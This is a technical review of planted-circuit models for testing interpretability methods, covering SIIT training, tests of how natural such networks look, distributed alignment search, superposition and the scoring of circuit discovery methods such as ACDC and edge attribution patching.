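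However, W can only mix what the compiled model already contains. A component that writes to the stream with the matrix A writes with A·W after compression. If A is all zeros, so is A·W, so the two idle components of the "x"-counting model stay at exactly zero.

Multiplying by W can't add structure to the working components either, though it makes many of their zero weights nonzero. For example, the MLP layer that computes the marks still writes along a single direction after compression, although that direction may now involve several dimensions.

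Lindner and colleagues could have constrained W less, for example by using a different matrix at each layer, or trained the other weights too. They point out that this might make the models more realistic but would do less to ensure that they follow the program. Even under the more restrictive version, the sorting model switched to a different code for its target positions.

### Comparing weight histograms

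Gupta and colleagues ran two tests of realism on their own models. One compares histograms of weights. They took the output matrix of the first MLP layer in four networks for frac_prevs: a compiled one, a natural one, one trained with IIT and one trained with SIIT. They centred the weights and computed the KL divergence between each pair of histograms. For histograms P and Q, the formula is:

```
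KL(P, Q) = sum over bins of  P(bin) · ln( P(bin) / Q(bin) )
```

A value of 0 means that the two histograms are identical.

| | Natural | Compiled | SIIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | | |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 9.83 | |
| IIT | 0.12 | 9.89 | 0.04 |

The SIIT weights are far closer to the natural weights than the compiled ones are. Gupta and colleagues call the histograms of the three trained networks indistinguishable, but 0.16 isn't negligible. For two bell curves with the same centre, it would mean that one is about 40% wider than the other. Some of this difference may be chance, since the networks are very small. The comparison includes only one natural network, so it doesn't show how much the histograms of two natural networks with different seeds would differ.

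The test also covers only one matrix for one task. That matrix belongs to a node in the circuit, the one that computes the marks. The strictness loss acts on nodes outside the circuit, so we would not expect SIIT's effect to be clearest in this matrix.

To make the comparison fair, Gupta and colleagues trained new networks with the same architecture as the compiled model instead of using the networks in the benchmark. For frac_prevs, the new network has four nodes, two of them outside the circuit, while the benchmark network has ten, with eight outside. The strictness loss therefore applied to fewer nodes in the new networks, which may be one reason the SIIT and IIT histograms are so similar.

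### Comparing accuracy as ACDC prunes

The other test compares how the networks behave when ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a method developed by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, removes connections from them. ACDC works backwards from the output, intervenes on each connection and removes it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. A higher threshold removes more of the network.

Gupta and colleagues replaced every node that ACDC rejected with its average value and measured the network's accuracy. Repeating this at many thresholds gives a curve for each network. They then calculated the correlation between the curves of different networks for the same task and averaged the results over five tasks:

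| | Natural | Compiled | SIIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 0.57 | | |
| SIIT | 0.80 | 0.64 | |
| IIT | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

On 11 randomly selected tasks, the SIIT curves consistently correlated better with the natural curves than the compiled curves did. Gupta and colleagues also averaged accuracy over all thresholds for each of the 16 main tasks, and by this measure too, the SIIT and natural networks were the most alike.

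These correlations are harder to interpret than they look. Accuracy tends to fall as the threshold rises, whatever the network, so even quite different networks have positively correlated curves. Here are two invented ones:

| Threshold | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Network B | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a medium threshold, A is always right and B is always wrong, yet their correlation is 0.56, almost the same as between the compiled and natural networks. A correlation of 0.80 is better, but it should be judged against a baseline well above zero. Correlation is also unaffected by constant differences, so a network whose accuracy was 40 percentage points lower than another's at every threshold would still have a correlation of 1 with it. Comparing average accuracies would reveal such a difference.

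Networks trained with IIT came slightly closer to natural ones than networks trained with SIIT on both tests. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because IIT leaves the nodes outside the circuit unconstrained, but they consider the differences too small to support any substantial claim. The differences are consistent with the worry that stricter training makes a network less natural. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with many seeds, in networks with more nodes outside the circuit.

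How well ACDC finds the circuits also provides indirect evidence. Gupta and colleagues scored it by AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks the true parts of a circuit above the other parts (1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance). ACDC's score for nodes was at least as high on the compiled model as on the SIIT model in almost all tasks, and its score for connections was at least as high in all but five. This supports the concern that compiled models make the problem too easy. It is weaker evidence that SIIT models are natural, because a network can be hard to analyse for other reasons. For example, adding random noise to a compiled model's weights would probably also make its circuit harder to find.

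Some later papers state the conclusion more broadly. Khan and colleagues write that the weight distributions and activations of SIIT models are close to those of naturally trained transformers. The histogram test supports this for the weights of one matrix, but neither test compares activations directly. The evidence better supports Tan and colleagues' narrower claim that SIIT brings the parameter distributions closer to those of conventional training.

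### Why a matching histogram isn't enough

A histogram records which values occur in a matrix but not where they are. We can therefore shuffle a matrix's entries without changing its histogram at all. Consider these two matrices:

```
1 0        1 1
0 1        0 0
```

Both matrices contain two ones and two zeros, so the KL divergence between their histograms is 0. The left matrix passes on both inputs unchanged. The right one combines them into a single number, so later layers can't recover the original two. Shuffling the entries within every matrix of a trained network would almost certainly break the network, but it would still get a perfect score on the histogram test.

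A model's histogram can also become more natural without the model getting closer to a trained one in any way that matters for interpretability. Lindner and colleagues mention that one could rotate a compiled model's residual stream so that its variables no longer line up with single dimensions. The rotated model would compute exactly the same function, but its histogram would look much more natural because most of the zeros would be gone.

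A matching histogram is necessary for a network to look natural, but not sufficient. The test rules out the crudest differences, and compiled models fail it badly. But SIIT and natural networks start from the same kind of random weights and change through the same kind of gradient descent. If training moves most weights only a little, both histograms will mainly show the starting values, and an untrained network might also pass.

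Any measure of naturalness needs to be tested on whether it can distinguish a natural network from an untrained or shuffled one. If it can't, a planted model's good score on it means little. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activations into separate meaningful features. Features from a transformer with random weights could get interpretability scores surprisingly similar to those from a fully trained one.

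### Which natural model to compare with

Gupta and colleagues compared each SIIT network with a natural one of the same size, trained on the same task. Only the training method differs, so the comparison shows what planting the algorithm changed. If they had compared a frac_prevs network with GPT-2, differences in size, data and number of tasks would have hidden any effect of the training method.

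Even when both networks are trained on the same task, the natural network may have learned a different algorithm. In frac_prevs, for example, it might bypass the MLP layer. The two networks' weights would then differ because they solve the task differently, not because swaps make training unnatural. One remedy is to train many natural networks, measure their IIA on the planted algorithm, and compare the SIIT model with those that score well.

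Even a close match would be weak evidence about language models, because a small network that only counts "x"s is itself unusual. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because models with a single task have too few features to show superposition. The natural networks in their comparison also have a single task, so a planted model could match them perfectly and still lack superposition, one of the properties that make language models hard to interpret.

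To find out whether a method's score would carry over to a language model, we need to use a language model as the comparison. We can then only use statistics that are comparable across model sizes, such as the share of a matrix's possible directions that it uses. Anyone who calls a model "realistic" should say what they compared it with, because different comparisons answer different questions.

### Singular values and effective rank

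Better statistics would depend on how a matrix's entries are arranged. The most useful starting point is the singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In the example above, the left matrix has singular values of 1 and 1, while the right one has about 1.41 and 0. Shuffling the entries changed these values but not the histogram, whereas rotating the residual stream does the reverse.

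Effective rank summarises the singular values in one number. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) gives the usual definition, where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values:

```
pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + ...)
effective rank = exp( − sum of pᵢ · ln pᵢ )
```

If all the non-zero singular values are equal, the effective rank is the number of them. It falls as a few become much larger than the rest, with a minimum of 1. The left matrix above has an effective rank of 2, and the right one has 1.

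Stable rank, an alternative measure, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) uses effective rank instead because stable rank can stay near 1 when one singular value is large, even if many other directions are active. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and twenty of 1 has a stable rank of only 1.2 but an effective rank of 13.9.

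Compiled matrices differ sharply from those in pretrained transformers in effective rank. The MLP output matrix that writes the marks in frac_prevs uses one direction, so its effective rank is exactly 1, and it stays at 1 after compression or rotation. *SMoA* (2026) cites earlier measurements of pretrained transformers in which the singular values fell gradually, with no sharp drop to zero, so the matrices had nearly full rank. Removing the small singular values could make the model's predictions worse. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes other work in which the large ones mattered even more, since deleting the top tenth severely damaged both prediction and reasoning.

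Effective rank also depends on how a network was trained, even when performance hardly changes. *Spectral Weight Decay* trains a 257-million-parameter language model with a penalty that pushes its weight matrices towards lower rank. At one setting, the average effective rank fell by a factor of 2.17, while the loss on new text rose by only 1.10%. A test of naturalness needs this sensitivity. But the sensitivity also means that effective rank has no single natural value, so the planted and natural networks must use the same optimiser and weight penalties.

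Another check is to compare the singular values with those of a random matrix. If a large m-by-n matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that nearly all its singular values lie between s·|√m − √n| and s·(√m + √n). For a 64-by-256 matrix, this range is 8s to 24s, so a singular value of 40s would be a sign of learned structure.

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) counts the singular values above this range but warns that the limit is only approximate for trained weights. *Diffract* (2026) sets the scale for its comparison with a randomised version of the matrix. Shuffling a planted network's matrices can serve the same purpose. If the matrices have the same singular values as their shuffled copies, the singular values show nothing that the histogram doesn't.

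*Diffract* also reports that in well-trained models, the largest singular values follow a power law, so very large ones are more common than in a random matrix. Not every matrix has such a tail. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) picks out the matrices that a power law fits significantly better than an exponential curve. This kind of test needs many singular values. The InterpBench network that doubles each number has a four-dimensional residual stream, so the matrices that read from it or write to it have at most four. That is too few to fit a curve to the tail, though effective rank still works.

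### Alignment between layers

Two matrices can each have natural singular values and still not work together. What matters is whether the later one reads from the directions that the earlier one writes to. For two directions given by vectors u and v of length 1 in a space with m dimensions, a simple measure of alignment is

```
alignment = m · (u · v)²
```

This averages 1 if the directions are unrelated and equals m if they are the same.

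*Transforming Rank* (2026) measures alignment between the two matrices of each MLP layer in GPT-2 Medium, also on a scale where 1 means unrelated. The average over all 1,024 directions was 0.96, but the value for the twenty most aligned directions was close to 5. A test that used only the overall average would therefore miss the learned alignment and might not distinguish GPT-2 Medium from an untrained network.

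Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracks effective rank and the alignment between layers during training in networks that process images, speech and text. He connects changes in these measures to memorisation. If that connection holds in very small transformers, the same measures might help show whether a planted network has learned a rule or stored a lookup table.

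In a planted model, alignment is most informative when measured between nodes that the algorithm connects. For frac_prevs, we would compare the main directions the MLP layer writes to with those the attention head reads from. In a compiled model, these align perfectly and no other directions are involved. In a natural network that uses the same algorithm, a few directions would probably align strongly, and the rest would align about as much as random directions do.

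### Activation norms and sparsity

Weights show what a network could do, while activations show what it does on actual inputs. *CircuitProbe* (2026) defines several simple statistics for them. If h is the residual stream before a layer and h′ the stream after it, these include:

- the size of the change, which is the length of h′ − h
- the growth in norm, which is the length of h′ divided by the length of h
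- the variance of the layer's output across inputs

Sparsity, the share of activations that are zero or close to it, is also easy to measure.

Compiled models have distinctive values on all of these. In frac_prevs, the idle components change the stream by exactly 0. The MLP layer increases the stream's length by 15%, from √3 to 2, at every "x" and changes nothing at other tokens. Gradient descent from random starting weights is very unlikely to produce such exact values.

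For SIIT models, the most important statistic to measure is how much each node's output varies across inputs. The strictness loss pushes nodes outside the circuit towards constant outputs, which ordinary training doesn't do. An SIIT network might therefore have two separate groups of nodes, one that varies with the input and one that barely does, whereas a natural network would have a more continuous range of variances.

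If so, this difference would be hard to remove, because it follows from the property that makes the answer key reliable. It would also let a method find the circuit just by picking the highest-variance nodes. The contrast could be weaker, though, because a natural network may also have idle nodes if it is larger than its task requires, and a node outside the circuit in an SIIT network can still vary in ways that later layers ignore.

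### Gradient size

SIIT models have very small gradients, a known difference that the histograms don't show. Gupta and colleagues noticed this when they inspected the models by hand, but they don't report any measurements.

Their suspicion that training to 100% caused this is mathematically plausible. In a task with fixed answers, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct answer's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. If further training raises p from 0.98 to 0.9996, the network gives the same answers, but the size of the gradient drops from 0.02 to 0.0004, a factor of 50. In numerical tasks, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error, so it also shrinks as the outputs improve.

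A change like this can leave the weights of earlier layers unchanged. With two possible answers, doubling the weights of the final step, which turns the residual stream into scores, raises p from 0.98 to 0.9996. The first MLP layer's output matrix, the one in the histogram test, would stay the same, but the gradient that reaches it would be about 24 times smaller.

We don't know whether planting a circuit or training for a long time makes the gradients small. A natural network trained until it was equally confident might have equally small gradients, so the networks being compared should have the same loss. InterpBench's later models could also help answer the question, because their training stopped at 99.9%. If their gradients are clearly larger than those of the 16 main models, that would support long training as the explanation, although the later models also differ in their optimiser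 settings and loss weights.

### A proposed test battery

The following set of tests is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. For each task, train 39 natural networks with the architecture, data and optimiser of the released model, changing only the seed. Stop each one when it reaches the planted model's loss.
2. Add three networks that ought to fail: the compiled model, an untrained network and a natural network with shuffled weight matrices. Drop any statistic that can't tell at least one of them from the natural networks.
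3. Compute the effective rank of every weight matrix as a share of its full rank, including the matrices of nodes outside the circuit.
4. Measure the alignment between the strongest directions of connected nodes.
5. Record the norm, sparsity and variance across inputs of each node's output. Report nodes inside and outside the circuit separately.
6. Measure the typical size of the gradient at each node's output, using the same inputs for every network.

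The comparison uses 39 natural networks because, if the planted model were another natural network, it would have the lowest or highest value among the 40 with a probability of 2/40, or 5%. With only ten natural networks, the probability would be 2/11, or 18%, so a value outside their range would be weak evidence that the planted model is unnatural. Natural networks of this size take little compute to train because they don't need the extra runs for swaps.

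Even with 39 networks, a natural model would fall outside the range on at least one of four independent statistics about 19% of the time, so it is better to repeat the tests over many tasks and look for statistics on which planted models fail repeatedly. A model that fails may still be suitable for some purposes. For example, small gradients may not affect a method that only swaps activations.

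## Whole components or distributed directions: how finely to specify the circuit

SIIT assigns each variable to a whole attention head or MLP layer, but natural networks often spread a variable over directions that several components share. For example, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) looks in GPT-2 small for the intermediate variables of a task that adds three numbers, and places each in a subspace (a set of directions) of the residual stream. Subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions gave similar results. An answer key that lists only heads and MLP layers can't describe a variable like this, so InterpBench can't score a method that looks for directions.

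### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to store three features, each either present or absent. It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so only A registers. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B register at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

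Both neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated features. The classic example is a neuron in an image network that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that polysemanticity differs from superposition. For example, two features could lie in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the two neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, but there would be no superposition, because there are as many dimensions as features.

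### Distributed alignment search

If a variable lies along a direction that several neurons share, swapping single neurons won't isolate it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) solves this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and rotates back.

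Their example is another small network for "and". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

```
h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
```

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. A suitable rotation undoes the mixing:

```
y1 =  0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2  =  x1
y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2  =  x2
```

Suppose the base is false–true and the source is true–true. Swapping the first variable should make the answer "true":

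| | h1 | h2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with the source's h1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the source's y1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Swapping the original units gives results that match the algorithm for 30 of the 32 possible swaps, and swapping the rotated coordinates gives a match for all 32. The network follows the algorithm in the rotated coordinates rather than in those of its individual neurons.

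For a layer of any size, let h_b and h_s be its activations on the base and the source. Let U be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap is then

```
swapped h = h_b + Uᵀ·U·(h_s − h_b)
```

The activations take the source's values along the k chosen directions and keep the base's values along all others. If k equals the number of dimensions, this is an ordinary swap of the whole layer.

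DAS finds U by gradient descent on the IIT loss, with the network's weights and the algorithm frozen. The researcher chooses k in advance, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns k.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm has one variable for each pair, which records whether its objects are equal. DAS found directions with an IIA of 100%, while the best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%. DAS also reached 100% in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another.

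However, a perfect score doesn't show that the subspace contains the variable itself. In BERT, the variable was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second rotation split the variable's subspace into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. Later layers could therefore work out the relation from these identities. The same test found no such split in the network that compares pairs, which seems to store equality itself.

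### Turning the search into a training method

DAS learns the directions while keeping the weights fixed. To plant a variable in a subspace, researchers would instead choose the directions U before training, keep them fixed, and train the weights on the same loss. Gupta and colleagues name subspace-level training as future work because it would allow them to evaluate DAS and sparse autoencoders.

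The strictness loss would also have to become finer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as dividing a layer into one subspace per variable and a leftover subspace that should be irrelevant to behaviour. In a planted model, training could enforce this by swapping activations in the leftover subspace between inputs and penalising any change in the output. The planted variables would then have to include everything that later steps need from that layer.

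In the residual stream, the choice of directions makes little difference because, layer normalisation aside, researchers can rotate the stream afterwards without changing what the model computes. They can't do this with the hidden neurons of an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. To get polysemantic neurons, they would therefore have to choose distributed directions in that layer.

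Even then, the planted variables wouldn't be in superposition, because DAS uses perpendicular directions, and two dimensions have room for only two of them. In the three-feature example, suppose only B is present in the base and only A is present in the source. Swapping the coordinate along A changes the activations from (−0.5, 0.87) to (1, 0.87), which inserts A but lowers the reading for B from 1 to 0.25. Adding A's direction to the base instead gives (0.5, 0.87), the correct state for A and B together. Planting superposition would need an intervention that adds directions in this way.

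As of November 2026, no one seems to have published a model whose weights were trained with DAS-style swaps to plant variables in chosen directions. Earlier projects tried parts of the idea using slices of a hidden vector, which are subspaces aligned with the network's own coordinates. The original IIT experiments assigned variables to slices, and Huang and colleagues gave each character 16 dimensions of T5-small, but neither project penalised the use of other dimensions.

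### The nearest attempt

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, put RASP variables into a subspace of GPT-2-large, a pretrained language model, without using interchange interventions. They compiled a program with Tracr, then trained GPT-2's weights jointly with a linear map from its residual stream to the compiled model's. The loss for each layer is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the mapped stream and the compiled one. Two further losses train the model to answer the task correctly and keep its predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's.

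They added one step that resembles a strictness loss. After the last layer they matched, they replaced everything outside the subspace with the corresponding part from another input. The model then had to give the right answer from the subspace alone.

| Task | Fine-tuning without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether several kinds of brackets balance | 100.0% | 99.9% |
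| Adding two whole numbers | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Counting "x"s | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Adding noise to the subspace reduced accuracy much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model uses the subspace. This doesn't show that it uses each variable the way the program does. Swapping the variables one at a time would test that, but neither the training nor the noise test does this.

Results on unfamiliar inputs were mixed. On bracket strings three times as long as those in training, the model was 98.5% accurate, compared with 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. But accuracy was only 0.9% on four-digit sums and 2.8% when counting "x"s in longer sequences. It was 4.6% when the other letter in the sequence changed from "y" to "z", which shouldn't affect the number of "x"s. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data.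 They suggest distilling the causal structure in future work, as IIT does.

### Can a flexible map match anything?

DAS only allows rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, given four more assumptions:

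- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the layers.

This is because each hidden state then identifies its input exactly. The map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it and give each variable its own coordinates. After a swap, it can turn the mixed coordinates into a hidden state that makes the network give the required answer. The map itself computes the algorithm, so we learn nothing about the network from the match.

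This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried to align an algorithm for indirect-object identification with Pythia, a family of language models, using reversible neural networks as maps. They got near-perfect IIA even for models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map worked at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. Flexible maps didn't work for every algorithm, though. In a separate experiment on comparing pairs, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that merely copies the first object, and Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their maps.

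The obvious reply is to allow only rotations. In the same Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, so they distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random networks that compare pairs. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose in networks whose hidden layers were far larger than the input. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks do, however, so allowing only rotations could miss real structure.

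Another reply is that the theorem only proves that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe it as extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data or works on new inputs. This objection applies less to the experiments, which measured IIA on held-out examples.

Restricting the map to rotations isn't completely safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, but nothing reads it, so it can't affect the output. Elsewhere in the layer, another direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Now swap the diagonal between the two. With invented values:

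| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "The man" | −2 | −1 | is |
| Source, "The woman" | 2 | −1 | is |
| Base with the diagonal swapped | 0 | 1 | are |

The difference in gender moves the activations along the diagonal, which also changes their value along the number direction. A researcher who looked only at the swap might conclude that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". *Parasite Features* reports that DAS, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, finds such spurious features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

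The training objective adds to the problem. Cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the swap produces the required answer with certainty, so training keeps pushing DAS toward larger effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the resulting effect can exceed that of swapping the whole layer, and warns that an intervention "trained to produce an output can create that output". Comparing the two effects is therefore a useful check.

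### Why it helps to fix the map first

The objection applies to a search in which the network is fixed and the map is adapted to it. For a planted model, researchers choose the map before they train the weights, so they can't fit it to accidents of the finished network. InterpBench's maps are also as simple as possible, since they use the output of a whole node unchanged. Agreement under swaps must then come from the weights. A fixed map also specifies where each variable belongs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement alone does not determine this.

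A complicated non-linear map could compute part of the algorithm even if it were fixed in advance, and the network would then need the map to complete the computation. For subspaces, a fixed rotation avoids this.

A fixed rotation could still give a spurious match like the one with gender and number, but a strictness loss on the leftover directions should penalise it. In that example, the leftover direction is the other diagonal. With "The woman" as the base and "The man" as the source, swapping in the source's value along the leftover direction moves the number direction from −1 to 1 and changes the verb to "are". This would add to the loss because the leftover direction shouldn't affect the output. DAS in its usual form has no such penalty.

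Flexible maps remain a problem for anyone who tests a search method on a planted model, because a high IIA may only reflect the flexibility of the method. If researchers had planted the directions, they could compare those with the directions the method found:

```
overlap = (1/k) · (sum of squared entries of U_found · U_plantedᵀ)
```

This measure equals 1 if the two subspaces are the same. For random k-dimensional subspaces in a layer with d dimensions, it averages k/d, which is about 0.06 when k = 4 and d = 64. Researchers can't calculate it for natural models because they don't know the right directions.

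### Several circuits through one MLP

In 2024, Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained several circuits into one model, giving each circuit its own attention heads but making them all pass through the same MLP layers. They wanted polysemantic neurons to arise naturally from gradient descent, so they didn't assign computations to subspaces that share neurons.

They used four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and extracting unique tokens. They first trained each circuit into its own model to check that a transformer could learn it. Then they wrote code that combines any selection of the algorithms into one high-level model, and trained a new network on it with their revised version of SIIT.

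Each input starts with a task-ID token, for example 0 for a bracket task and 1 for a letter task, and a spare attention head is assigned to read it. The task ID causes a problem for swaps when the base is a string of letters and the source is a string of brackets. Swapping in the source's task ID changes the task to checking whether the letters balance, but the bracket algorithm doesn't define an output for letters.

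Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered allowing swaps only between inputs from the same task, but then nothing would train the head that reads the task ID. Using only tasks with the same vocabulary would have ruled out many combinations. Instead, they replaced each token outside the algorithm's vocabulary with a random token from it, so every letter became an opening or closing bracket. The network can't predict the random choices, so these swaps may add noise to training.

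Anders and Garriga-Alonso calculated accuracies on the validation data they had used during training, with 2,000 sequences per circuit. These accuracies measure how well the network performs its tasks and follows the algorithms, but not whether its neurons are polysemantic. The researchers ran out of time to test this, and describe the models as "hopefully polysemantic".

Sharing an MLP layer may not make neurons polysemantic, because a network with room to spare can still give each task its own neurons. Anders and Garriga-Alonso note that superposition needs either many more tasks or a narrower network. The tasks also resemble each other, since both bracket tasks depend on the difference between opening and closing brackets, and both letter tasks depend on whether a token repeats an earlier one. A neuron that served both bracket tasks might represent a single feature with two uses, in which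 case it wouldn't be polysemantic.

A simple test would swap one hidden neuron at a time and record which tasks the swap affects. A neuron that matters for both a bracket task and a letter task would be a good candidate. Backup neurons could hide some effects, so the test should also swap small groups of neurons.

### When a sparse autoencoder fails

The models were meant for testing sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features. On a planted model, we hope some of these features match the algorithm's variables.

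Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out a circular problem. If the expected features don't appear, we can't tell from that alone whether the autoencoder failed or SIIT didn't plant the variables as intended.

The problem arises because SIIT trains a node's effect but not its internal code. For example, the MLP layer in frac_prevs can pass every swap while writing a different code for each letter. An autoencoder that found one feature per letter would then describe the network correctly but differ from the answer key.

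To find out whether the autoencoder or the answer key is wrong, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the autoencoder. They could look for a direction in the MLP layer's output that has the same effect when swapped as the whole layer does, while swapping everything else in the layer has no effect. If such a direction exists and the autoencoder misses it, the autoencoder is probably at fault. If none exists, the answer key should not have listed a single feature. Researchers can also run the autoencoder on a compiled model after rotating its residual stream. The directions are then known exactly, so a failure can't be due to the planting.

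### What each option lets a tester check

| What researchers fix in advance | Example | What a tester can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole node for each variable | InterpBench | Whether a method finds the right nodes | How a node encodes its variable |
| A slice of coordinates for each variable | Huang and colleagues' T5-small | Whether a method finds the right slice | Whether other coordinates also carry the variable |
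| The variables of a compiled model, in a learned subspace | Vergara-Browne and Soto's GPT-2-large | Whether a method recovers the variables' values | Whether each variable has the right effect |
| Several circuits that share an MLP layer | Anders and Garriga-Alonso's models | Whether a method separates the tasks | Whether the tasks share neurons |
| Chosen directions across shared neurons | None published, it seems | Whether a method finds the right directions | How natural the network would look |

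Specifying whole nodes is precise enough for methods that only identify heads and MLP layers, and it leaves the encoding inside each node to gradient descent, as in a natural network. Methods that look for features need known directions, but fixing these directions in advance may make the network less natural, because gradient descent no longer determines them. An easy first step would be to check the existing multi-circuit models for neurons shared between circuits. If those models already have polysemantic neurons, researchers could measure the directions after training instead of imposing them.

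## Scoring circuit discovery methods on the trained models

Circuit discovery methods look for the attention heads, MLP layers and connections that a model uses to perform a task. On a planted-circuit model, we can compare what they find with the connections the model was trained to have.

### From a ranking of edges to a score

Most of these methods score the importance of each connection, or edge, and keep the edges that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold excludes more false edges but also more true ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore run each method at many settings and summarise the results as an edge AUROC.

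Consider a network with one MLP layer, M, followed by one attention head, A. Counting the input and the output, it has four nodes and six possible edges. The planted circuit is the chain input → M → A → output. Suppose a method scores the edges like this:

| Edge | Planted? | Score | Share of true edges kept so far | Share of false edges kept so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M → A | Yes | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
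| A → output | Yes | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| input → A | No | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| input → M | Yes | 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| M → output | No | 0.2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| input → output | No | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row shows the result of lowering the threshold just far enough to include that edge. Plotting the share of true edges included against the share of false ones gives the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Here the curve has a height of 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 2/9 + 2/3 = 8/9, or 0.89. Comparing every true edge with every false one gives the same number, because the true edge has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs. The exception is input → M against input → A.

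The result also depends on how many thresholds we try. If we looked only at the circuits with two and six edges, we would join the points (0, 2/3) and (1, 1) with a straight line and get an area of 0.83 for the same ranking.

The methods treat a head's query, key and value inputs as separate nodes. Before scoring, Gupta and colleagues merge these nodes into whole heads in both the discovered circuit and the answer key. In a network with two layers of four heads each, this reduces the number of possible edges from 110 to 54.

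### How the methods work

**ACDC** intervenes on one edge at a time and removes those with too little effect. Each test depends on which edges it has already removed, so it can't run all the tests at once.

**Subnetwork probing** (SP) keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a mask with one number per node, which controls whether that node stays in the circuit. Gradient descent trains the mask to preserve the network's behaviour, with a penalty on the number of nodes kept. A stronger penalty gives a smaller circuit. Edge-level SP learns a mask over edges instead.

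**Edge attribution patching** (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once, without testing them one by one:

```
estimated effect = (value on source − value on base) · gradient
```

The gradient measures how steeply the loss responds to a small change in what the edge carries, so the estimate assumes that a large change has a proportional effect.

**EAP with integrated gradients** (EAP-IG) replaces the single gradient with the average gradient over several points between the base and the source. Gupta and colleagues used ten points.

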